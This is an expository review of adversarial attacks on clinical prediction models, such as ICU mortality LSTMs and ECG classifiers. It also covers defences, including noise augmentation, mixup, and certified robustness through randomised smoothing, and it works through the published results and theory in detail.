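# Adversarial robustness of clinical prediction models and the effect of data augmentation

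## Clinical time series, prediction models and adversarial perturbations

Clinical prediction models use measurements that hospitals collect during routine care to estimate the chance that a patient will die, develop sepsis or have an abnormal heart rhythm. Many recent models are deep neural networks, which learn the relation between measurements and outcomes from thousands of past cases. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a model still predicts correctly after someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Standard training tends to produce networks with little robustness. Researchers have tried several remedies, including data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples to the training set.

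In an early intensive care study, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 37,559 records to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of six vital signs and thirteen laboratory values. They then searched for small edits that would reverse the network's correct predictions. For one patient whom the model expected to survive, the edits raised the carbon dioxide pressure in the arterial blood and lowered sodium and creatinine. (The kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, so a doctor would more often take a lower value as good news.) For more than half of the patients, the researchers could turn "survives" into "dies" by changing about 3% of the entries, or roughly 27 of 912, none of them by more than 15% of that variable's range. An algorithm with full knowledge of the network chose those entries, so the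 result applies to deliberately chosen edits rather than random errors.

### Hospital records and ECGs

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database often used in this field. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes de-identified data on patients admitted to critical care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Nurses verified vital signs about once an hour, while laboratory results exist only for the times when somebody ordered a test. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, but most of the laboratory cells are empty when the data are laid out on an hourly grid. The gaps are informative because clinicians test more often when a patient worries them. A successor, MIMIC-IV, covers admissions to the same hospital from 2008 to 2019, according to *Swarm Learning And Clinical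 Data*, but much of the robustness work still uses MIMIC-III.

Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, turned MIMIC-III into a standard test of mortality prediction. The task is to predict death before discharge from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. Excluding shorter stays halved the cohort to 21,139 stays, of which 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. The training set has 17,903 stays and the test set 3,236. The input has 17 variables. If an interval has several measurements of a variable, the benchmark uses the last one. If it has none, the benchmark carries the previous value forward, or uses a preset "normal" value if there is no previous one. Each variable also has a mask, a 0-or-1 input that marks whether the value was measured or filled in. Because categorical variables take up several 0-or-1 inputs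 each, there are 76 numbers per hour, which *Transfer Learning for Clinical Time Series Analysis using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) breaks down into 59 value inputs and 17 masks.

These details affect how an attack can be interpreted. An algorithm that nudges all 76 inputs will produce mask values such as 0.93 and fractional category memberships, which no hospital system could record. Sun and colleagues, who did not use this benchmark, filled gaps with the patient's own average over time and did not restrict which cells the attack could change, so some of the values it edited may have been imputed rather than measured. They also kept the most recent 48 hours of each record, whereas the benchmark keeps the first 48. For a patient who died, the most recent 48 hours may include the final hours of life, which probably makes the prediction easier. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not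 directly comparable.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin, hundreds of times a second. At 500 samples a second, ten seconds from a single lead gives 5,000 evenly spaced values in one unit, usually with no gaps. Neighbouring samples depend heavily on each other. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) uses the ECG as a textbook example of time series classification, in which a model trained on traces from healthy people and people with heart disease must tell whether a new trace shows a pathology. A cardiologist can judge whether an altered trace still looks like a heartbeat more easily than anyone can make a similar judgement about an altered table of laboratory values.

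Both Harutyunyan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that works through the record hour by hour and carries a running summary along. At hour $t$ the summary $s_t$ is

$$s_t = k_t \odot s_{t-1} + a_t \odot g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is what the network computes from the new measurements and its own previous output, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $k_t$ and $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new hour to let in. A final layer converts the last output into a probability of death. Convolutional networks, a common choice for ECGs, slide short learned filters along the trace, so that a filter responds to a given wave shape wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses into a score for each class of rhythm.

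### Perturbations and their budgets

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $y$ the correct label. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any entry, so every entry may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

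The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. Changing 27 entries of a 912-entry record by 0.15 each gives a perturbation with an $L_\infty$ size of 0.15, an $L_1$ size of about 4.1 and an $L_2$ size of about 0.78. Changing all 912 entries by 0.15 leaves the $L_\infty$ size the same but raises the $L_1$ size to about 137 and the $L_2$ size to about 4.5. Sun and colleagues wanted few edits, reasoning that many simultaneous ones could amount to giving the patient a new disease. Their attack therefore minimises the sum of two terms, one that falls as the model's output moves towards the wrong label and one proportional to the $L_1$ size of the change, rather than working within a fixed budget.

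An $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret unless we know how the variables were scaled, as well as which norm was used. Sun and colleagues rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, so 0.15 is 15% of its range. Harutyunyan and colleagues subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, which would make 0.15 a much smaller change for most variables.

The right perturbation budget is also less clear for a hospital record than for a photograph. In image work, $\varepsilon$ is meant to approximate the largest change the eye fails to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a justification that applies more easily to clinical data, which is that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of the sensor. For a blood test, that would mean the precision of the assay. Few attacks on clinical models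 keep to so strict a limit, and Sun and colleagues state that they put no tight constraints on theirs.

### How an attack finds the perturbation

Training a network means computing how the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, changes with each of the parameters $\theta$. The same calculation gives the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

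$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign, and moves every entry of the input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the same $L_\infty$ budget could raise it more. The method is also exact for logistic regression. It works on deep networks because they are close enough to linear over short distances and because small changes add up across many inputs.

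Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ a projection that brings the result back inside the budget. With an $L_\infty$ budget the projection just clips each entry to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget, recomputes the gradient after each step because the loss surface bends, and repeats the whole run from other starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that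 no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence comes from small images, and they allowed that isolated worse points could exist.

Both methods are white-box attacks, because they need the gradient and therefore full access to the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or trains a substitute model on similar data and attacks that, hoping the perturbation also fools the original model. Black-box attacks can be much less effective. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% under black-box attacks.

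*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on healthcare AI, examines what access different attackers would have to a hospital's model. Clinicians can usually query the model and influence its input but cannot see inside it. Patients generally have no access to the model, though they can falsify data that they supply themselves, which telemedicine makes easier. An outside company that hosts the model may know everything about it. On this account, the white-box attacker assumed in most experiments, who has full knowledge of the model, is rare in practice, so white-box results are better read as a measure of the model's worst case than as a prediction of real attacks. The review also found that only about 2% of the security studies it covered concerned disease risk prediction, compared with 41.1% for diagnosis from images.

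### Four things called robustness

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) identified eight distinct concepts of robustness across 274 publications. Four senses of the word matter here: resistance to adversarial perturbations, random noise, measurement error, and a change of hospital or population. Authors often cite evidence about one sense to support claims about another, and this inference is sometimes sound but often not.

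Random noise moves each value up or down independently of what the model has learned, so its effects on the output largely cancel. An adversarial perturbation of the same size moves every value in the direction that increases the loss, so the effects add up. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that raising a network's resistance to $L_2$ adversarial perturbations provably raises its resistance to random noise. Training on random noise does much less for adversarial robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports a moderate gain from training image classifiers on Gaussian noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found almost no gain. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 86.2% after training with random noise of the same maximum size. A clinical model that has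 become robust to random noise may therefore be just as easy to attack as before.

Measurement errors cluster in time and are often larger than any attack budget, so they differ from both simple random noise and deliberately chosen perturbations. A slipping blood-pressure cuff may read low for three hours, and a typing error can change a value by a factor of ten. Sun and colleagues used their attack to draw conclusions about measurement errors, arguing that small errors in creatinine, carbon dioxide pressure and sodium could introduce a serious vulnerability into the assessment of the patients they examined. The attack shows that a damaging combination of errors exists, but estimating how often a laboratory produces it would require data on real errors.

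A good score against PGD is weak evidence that a model will work well at another hospital, where the patients, devices, test-ordering habits (and with them the pattern of missing values) and death rate can all differ. The largest study of how robustness to artificial perturbations relates to robustness under natural shifts concerns photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, transferred little or not at all to naturally occurring differences between datasets. As a partial exception, adversarially trained models did better on neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 percentage points in one dataset. But their ordinary accuracy was low enough that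 they typically still did worse there than comparable models without such training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect mixed results, because adversarial perturbations can help or harm under a shift, depending on how separable the features are and how strongly the training data tie the label to an incidental feature.

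### Training methods and scores

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples and gives each copy the label of its original. In *A comprehensive survey and comparative analysis of time series data augmentation*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish random transformations (added noise, stretched time), mixtures of existing patterns, and samples from generative models for medical time series. The method assumes that the label is still correct after the alteration. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a minor change to a physiological signal can remove the feature that defined its class. Hasan and colleagues regard this problem as mostly unsolved.

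Regularisation is a penalty or constraint in training that favours simpler or smoother models. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step.

Adversarial training replaces training inputs with perturbed ones that an attack recomputes against the current state of the model. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

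where the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its results. It resembles augmentation, with a difference that Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out: augmentation normally uses variations that one expects to meet in real data, whereas adversarial training uses inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally but that expose flaws in the model.

Studies of clinical models mostly report one of two scores. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so it can make a model look better than it is. Sun and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.91 and flagged 81% of the patients who died, but only 41% of the patients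 it flagged died.

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. It can also mislead when outcomes are rare. On the MIMIC-III benchmark, a model that predicts survival for every patient is right about 87% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5. Because no perturbation can change its predictions, its robust accuracy is also about 87% at every $\varepsilon$.

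## What theory says augmentation can and cannot do

Logistic regression is simple enough to work through by hand, and it already shows much of the difference between random noise and an attack. With 19 variables over 48 hours, as in Sun and colleagues' mortality study, the model has 912 inputs. It computes the log-odds of death as a weighted sum of these inputs plus a constant, $z = w\cdot x + b$, and the predicted risk is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker may change each input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

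The attacker increases the predicted risk most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the log-odds, so 912 changes add 2.28. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, this raises the log-odds from −2.20 to 0.08 and the risk to about 52%. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel. The total change in log-odds then has a standard deviation of about 0.08 (0.0025 × √912), and even an increase of two standard deviations raises the risk only to about 11%.

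In general, the attack moves the log-odds by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, while the coin tosses move them with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If all the weights are equal, the attack's effect is about 30 times that standard deviation, the largest ratio possible with 912 inputs. A model with a single weight of 1.51 on one input and zeros elsewhere would have the same $L_2$ norm, but the attack and the coin toss would both move its log-odds by 0.08. The weakness therefore comes from many small weights adding up, and longer records make it worse. Doubling the number of inputs with the same weights would double the effect of the attack but multiply the effect of the coin tosses by only 1.4.

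### Noise training as a gradient penalty

The oldest form of augmentation adds fresh random noise to each training example every time the network sees it. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does to the function that the network learns. Let the noise $\xi$ have mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in every input, independently. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

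$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi\cdot\nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Now square the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi$ vanish because the noise has mean zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 + \eta^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The last term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. Given plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the best $f(x)$ is the average outcome among cases with input $x$, plus a correction of order $\eta^2$. The average of $f(x)-y$ over those cases is therefore also of order $\eta^2$, even though individual errors need not be small, and the whole term is of order $\eta^4$. This leaves ordinary training plus a penalty on the squared input gradient, a kind of smoothness penalty known as Tikhonov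 regularisation.

For linear regression, adding noise to the inputs is exactly equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) likewise derives a Tikhonov penalty on first derivatives for neural networks. Bishop pointed out that one could minimise the penalty directly instead of adding noise, which is the idea behind explicit gradient penalties.

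An attack within an $L_\infty$ budget raises the loss, to first order, by a different quantity:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1.$$

The gap between the two is large in the worked example. For the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, Bishop's penalty on a logistic regression is $\tfrac12\eta^2 p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$. For the patient with a 10% risk, who in fact survives, the loss is 0.105, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds about 0.0003. The attack adds 0.63, though the first-order formula gives only 0.23 because the loss curves upwards. Training on noise therefore barely penalizes a weakness that an attacker can fully exploit. Noise helps the prediction as often as it hurts, so its first-order effect cancels and only a second-order one is left. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks even that for confident predictions,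 and at a risk of 1% the penalty is about a ninth of what it is at 10%.

The two formulas also use different norms, which matters for hospital data. Suppose a laboratory measured a value once and the data pipeline carried it forward, so that 48 hourly inputs hold the same number. A model can give this value a total weight of 1 by putting all the weight on one hour or 1/48 on each, and its predictions on unaltered records will be identical. Spreading the weight cuts the noise penalty 48-fold. But an attacker who can change every hour by $\varepsilon$ can still move the log-odds by $\varepsilon$, so the model is less sensitive to noise but no harder to attack.

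Noise training can still help. The $L_1$ norm of a gradient is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times its $L_2$ norm, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so a strong enough penalty must also limit the attack. But with 912 inputs the factor is about 30, and noise strong enough to overcome it may also shrink the weights that carry real information, besides taking the model outside the range where Bishop's approximation holds. This fits the very small gain that Goodfellow and colleagues got from noise training on handwritten digits.

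### Transformations that leave the label unchanged

Other augmentations encode an invariance, that is, a transformation that should leave the prediction the same. Examples are scaling an ECG slightly or shifting it in time. Let $T_a(x)$ be the input after a transformation of strength $a$, with $T_0(x)=x$. If training succeeds completely, $f(T_a(x)) = f(x)$ for every small $a$, and differentiating at $a=0$ gives

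$$\nabla f(x)\cdot v = 0, \qquad v = \frac{d}{da}T_a(x)\Big|_{a=0}.$$

The model is now flat along $v$, but the equation does not constrain it in any direction at right angles to $v$. Scaling and shifting a 5,000-sample ECG trace flatten the model along two directions and leave the other 4,998 unconstrained. Merging neighbouring clinical events, an augmentation specific to hospital records, has the same limit.

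The 912-input model can be perfectly invariant and just as vulnerable as before. Suppose the modeller wants it to ignore calibration errors that add the same amount to all 48 values of a variable. This gives 19 transformations, one per variable, and the model is invariant to all of them if the weights on each variable sum to zero. Give each variable 24 weights of +0.05 and 24 of −0.05. No calibration error of any size can now move the prediction, but the attacker, who chooses the sign of each change separately, still moves the log-odds by 2.28. (Few modellers would want the full version, since it throws away the patient's average creatinine. A partial version would constrain the attacker even less.)

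This augmentation addresses the right problem if the main concern is miscalibrated devices. It helps against a deliberate attacker only to the extent that the chosen transformations happen to cover the input directions in which the model's output changes fastest, and nobody chooses transformations on that basis. Adversarial training searches for those directions.

### What mixup is proved to do

Mixup builds new training examples by averaging existing ones. The modeller picks two examples and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, usually from a Beta distribution, and trains on

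$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

A blend of 70% of a survivor's record with 30% of the record of a patient who died gets the label 0.3. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, expanded the resulting loss to second order, much as Bishop had done for noise, and obtained the ordinary loss plus three penalty terms. One of these is proportional to

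$$\nabla f(x_i)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)(r-x_i)^\top\big]\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

where $r$ is a randomly chosen training example. It is the average squared slope of the model along the lines that join patient $i$ to the other patients. The invariance argument applies again here. Where patients hardly ever differ from each other in some direction, this term hardly constrains the slope. An hour-by-hour zigzag in sodium is a plausible case, since no real patient shows one, but an attacker could still write it into a record.

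Another of the three terms gives mixup an advantage over noise. Averaging an example with the rest pulls it towards the centre of the data, and the first-order effect does not cancel because the pull has a consistent direction. The pull usually moves correctly classified examples towards the decision boundary. The resulting penalty has the same form as the first-order increase in loss from an $L_2$ attack.

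Zhang and colleagues turned this into a theorem, first for logistic regression and then for fully connected networks with ReLU units (which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero). They proved that the mixup loss is at least as large as the loss under an $L_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon_i\sqrt d$ on each example, with both losses approximated to second order. Lowering the mixup loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the attacked loss. The protected size is

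$$\varepsilon_i = \big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\,x_i)\big|\; c_x\; \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda],$$

where $c_x\sqrt d$ is a lower bound on the length of every input vector and the average uses a slightly reweighted distribution of $\lambda$. In a small test network with 10 inputs and 100 data points, the lowest cosine rose from about 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and several examples ended above 0.8. If the inputs have $c_x=1$ and $\lambda$ is uniform, the average is 1/3, so a cosine of 0.06 protects against an attack that changes each entry by about 0.02.

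The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to clinical models. It requires the model to classify every training example correctly, but death in intensive care is hard to predict, and a mortality model that gets every training patient right has probably memorised some of them. The network version also requires that $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, which does not generally hold for networks with bias terms or the smooth gates of an LSTM, the standard model on the MIMIC-III benchmark. Long training may undo the benefit of mixup. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes work in which models trained with mixup got worse again after many epochs, apparently because the mixed labels contain noise that the network eventually fits.

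Zhang and colleagues claim protection only against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave PGD and other multi-step attacks to future work. They found the second-order approximation close to the true mixup loss, but they checked it on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The theorem gives a good reason to expect mixup to provide some resistance to FGSM, but experiments are needed to determine whether it helps an ECG classifier against stronger attacks.

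### Why robust learning may need more data

All of these methods reuse the same patients. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robustness. In their main model, the inputs of one class scatter around a mean vector $\theta$ and those of the other around $-\theta$. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and the scatter has a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$ for $d$ inputs, or about 5.5 for 912 inputs. A single input barely distinguishes the classes, but all 912 together distinguish them reliably. A learner can reach 99% accuracy from one labelled example by using that example as the weight vector.

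Robustness to an $L_\infty$ attack requires more examples. Up to constants, with $d$ inputs and an attack budget of $\varepsilon$, the number of examples $n$ must be at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for budgets up to 1/4. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

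The proof uses the fact that, after a few noisy examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is a vector $\bar z$ with small entries. An attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from the inputs of the positive class and add it to those of the negative class. The two classes are then indistinguishable given only those examples, so no classifier trained on them can do better than chance on average. The attack is within the allowed perturbation if no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. It also works on every model trained on the same data, so the attacker needs no access to the model.

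The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, including one that first augments the data with a thousand noisy copies of each example. Augmentation can get around the bound only by adding knowledge that the examples do not contain, such as the fact that a certain transformation leaves the outcome unchanged.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a second model, where every input is either −1 or +1. They found that linear classifiers again need many more examples, but that rounding each input to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robustness too. The masks in the MIMIC-III benchmark are also binary, so a hospital could protect them by rounding. Blood pressure and creatinine are continuous and look more like the data in the first model.

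Experiments on images support the same conclusion. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, against about 87% of clean ones. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did. The MIMIC-III benchmark has perhaps 2,400 deaths among its training stays. We can't use a Gaussian model to calculate the sample size this benchmark would need, but a dataset that supports a good AUROC may well be too small for a robust model. Collecting more data might not close the gap between robust and standard models, since *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that more data can also widen it.

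### Randomised smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee if the model uses it at prediction time as well as in training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, that makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. If the leading class has a probability of at least $p_A>\tfrac12$ under the noise, they proved that $g$ returns the same class for every perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

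$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is certified robustness: a proof that no perturbation within a stated size, however cleverly chosen, changes the prediction.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to overturn for a given vote share at $x$, which is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. For that classifier, a perturbation $\delta$ lowers the leading class's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<R$. Any other classifier with the same vote share gives the leading class at least this probability. The bound requires no assumptions about the underlying network, so it applies to both LSTMs and convolutional networks.

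With $\sigma=0.25$ and a 90% vote, $R = 0.25\times1.28 = 0.32$. A perturbation of this size spread evenly over 912 entries changes each by about 0.011. The attack in the worked example changed each by 0.05 and had an $L_2$ size of 1.51, nearly five times the certified radius. The 90% must be a lower confidence bound rather than the observed vote share. If 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies vote for a class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 87% and the radius falls to 0.28.

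A network trained only on clean inputs may fail on noisy ones, leaving the vote without a clear winner. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ on inputs with the same noise that they used for voting. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the noise-trained network on its own. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best model for a radius of 0.5 had 67% ordinary accuracy and certified correct predictions for 49% of images. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

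Certification is also slow. The standard procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet image because it classified 100,000 noisy copies of each. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about that many copies even if the classifier gives them all the same label. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of images. These delays could perhaps be acceptable for a mortality score that a hospital updates once an hour, but they would be harder to accommodate in a bedside arrhythmia alarm.

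Clinicians often want a risk rather than a class, and the theory also covers risks. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result for models with an output between 0 and 1, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the same closed-form limits for the probability of a class under noise. An average output of $p$ stays between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$ for any perturbation of $L_2$ size up to $r$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $r=0.1$, a perturbation of only about 0.003 per entry, the interval is wide, and an average risk of 10% can fall to 4.6% or rise to 18.9%.

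A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that predicts survival for every patient would have an unlimited certified radius. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, says the guarantee covers additive perturbations. The size of an additive perturbation is a poor measure of some clinical changes. Moving a heartbeat a few milliseconds later changes many samples by a large amount, so the shifted trace can lie far outside the certified radius even though a cardiologist would read it the same way.

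### Certificates for time series

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested smoothing on six general time-series datasets, none of them clinical. To try to make the vote more stable, they also trained one network on copies of the series with random parts masked, then combined its predictions under five fixed masks. On recordings of cricket umpires' gestures, a convolutional network smoothed with $\sigma=0.4$ reached 83% accuracy and an average certified radius of 0.81, or 0.047 per entry when spread evenly over 300 time points.

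Chlorine measurements from a water network were much harder to defend. A PGD attack of $L_2$ size 0.25 succeeded against 98% of cases on the undefended model, 55% with plain smoothing and 24% with the masks. At size 1.0, the rates were 100%, 96% and 84%. More noise raised the average radius on this dataset above 3, but accuracy settled at about 55% for every architecture, which suggests the models mostly guessed the most common class. The masks also worked less well on a network with an LSTM component, which the researchers attributed to sequential models' sensitivity to missing values. This is discouraging for hospital records, where most laboratory cells are empty to begin with.

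*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) adapts smoothing to certify anomaly detectors in dynamic time warping distance. This distance stretches or compresses the time axis to line up two series before comparing them, so a shifted signal, such as a late heartbeat, counts as a small change. The method works with any anomaly detector, and the paper presents the certificate as the first of its kind.

In medicine, *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a neural network that sets antibiotic doses. It proves a property of the network's inputs and outputs which implies that automated dosing never takes a patient above the therapeutic range, however long it continues. The guarantee covers the safety of the doses rather than the stability of a prediction, and the network was trained on synthetic dosing data rather than patient records.

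## Experiments that attack clinical models

How large a perturbation a clinical model can withstand depends on the weights it learns in training, so researchers can't determine it from theory alone. They measure it by training a network on patient data and then attacking it. The mortality study by Sun and colleagues is an early and detailed example.

### The intensive-care mortality network

Of the 37,559 records in the study, 4,153 (11.1%) ended in death. To keep the network from always predicting survival, Sun and colleagues dropped survivors from the training data until the two groups were balanced. They trained five networks, each on four fifths of the data, and tested each on the remaining fifth. Every network had an LSTM layer with 128 units followed by layers of 32 and 2 units. Sun and colleagues attacked only the records that a network had classified correctly.

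Balancing the training data affects what a successful attack means. A network trained on equal numbers of survivors and deaths should output 0.5 for a patient whose record is equally typical of both groups. In the full population, where 11% die, that patient's risk is about 11%. If the outputs are well calibrated to the balanced data, an attack turns "survives" into "dies" by pushing the estimated risk from below 11% to just above it. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the estimated risk may have barely moved in some successful attacks.

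For a record $x$ with current label $y$ and target label $\tilde y$, the attack minimises

$$\max\big\{z_y(x') - z_{\tilde y}(x'),\, -\kappa\big\} + \lambda\,\|x'-x\|_1,$$

where $z_y$ and $z_{\tilde y}$ are the network's raw scores for the two labels. With the usual setting of $\kappa=0$, the first term reaches zero when the label flips, and there is no further reward for a more confident error. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then shrinks the changes, setting any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer edits, but each has to be bigger.

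Sun and colleagues ran the attack with a range of values for $\lambda$ and kept the result with the lowest score on

$$D = \sqrt{m^2 + 2q^2},$$

where $m$ is the largest change to any entry and $q$ the share of entries changed. They doubled the weight on $q$ because they cared more about keeping the edits few. But for a typical success, with $m=0.15$ and $q=0.03$, the first term is 0.0225 and the second only 0.0018, so in practice the score mostly measures the largest change.

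Changing a prediction from "dies" to "survives" was harder than the reverse, for which more than half of the attacks succeeded at about these values. The paper doesn't explain why, but it notes that records far from the decision boundary need larger changes. Patients whose deaths the network correctly predicted may have been further from that boundary.

In both directions, the edits clustered in the last hours before the prediction. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's gradual loss of earlier information. If the network keeps 90% of its running summary from one hour to the next, an edit made 24 hours before the end retains about 8% of its effect. Padding may also explain the clustering. The median record was 32 hours long, and the researchers added placeholder values to the front of records shorter than 48 hours to bring them to that length. As a result, in half of the records,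 at least the first 16 hours contained no measurements for the attack to change.

For sodium, the timing of a change can determine the direction of its effect. In the two patients the paper examines closely, raising sodium around eight hours before the prediction pushed the network towards predicting survival, while raising it in the final hour pushed the network towards predicting death. A network that had learned to respond to the trend in sodium as well as its level would behave this way.

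### Which measurements were most susceptible

Sun and colleagues defined a susceptibility score to compare variables across patients. For each variable and hour, they multiplied the largest change the attack made in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that entry. They then summed these products over the 48 hours to get one score per variable.

| Variable | "Survives" to "dies" (rank of 19) | "Dies" to "survives" (rank of 19) |
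|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.64 (1) | 1.48 (2) |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 0.61 (2) | 0.43 (9) |
| Bicarbonate | 0.57 (3) | 0.56 (4) |
| Glucose | 0.51 (4) | 0.13 (16) |
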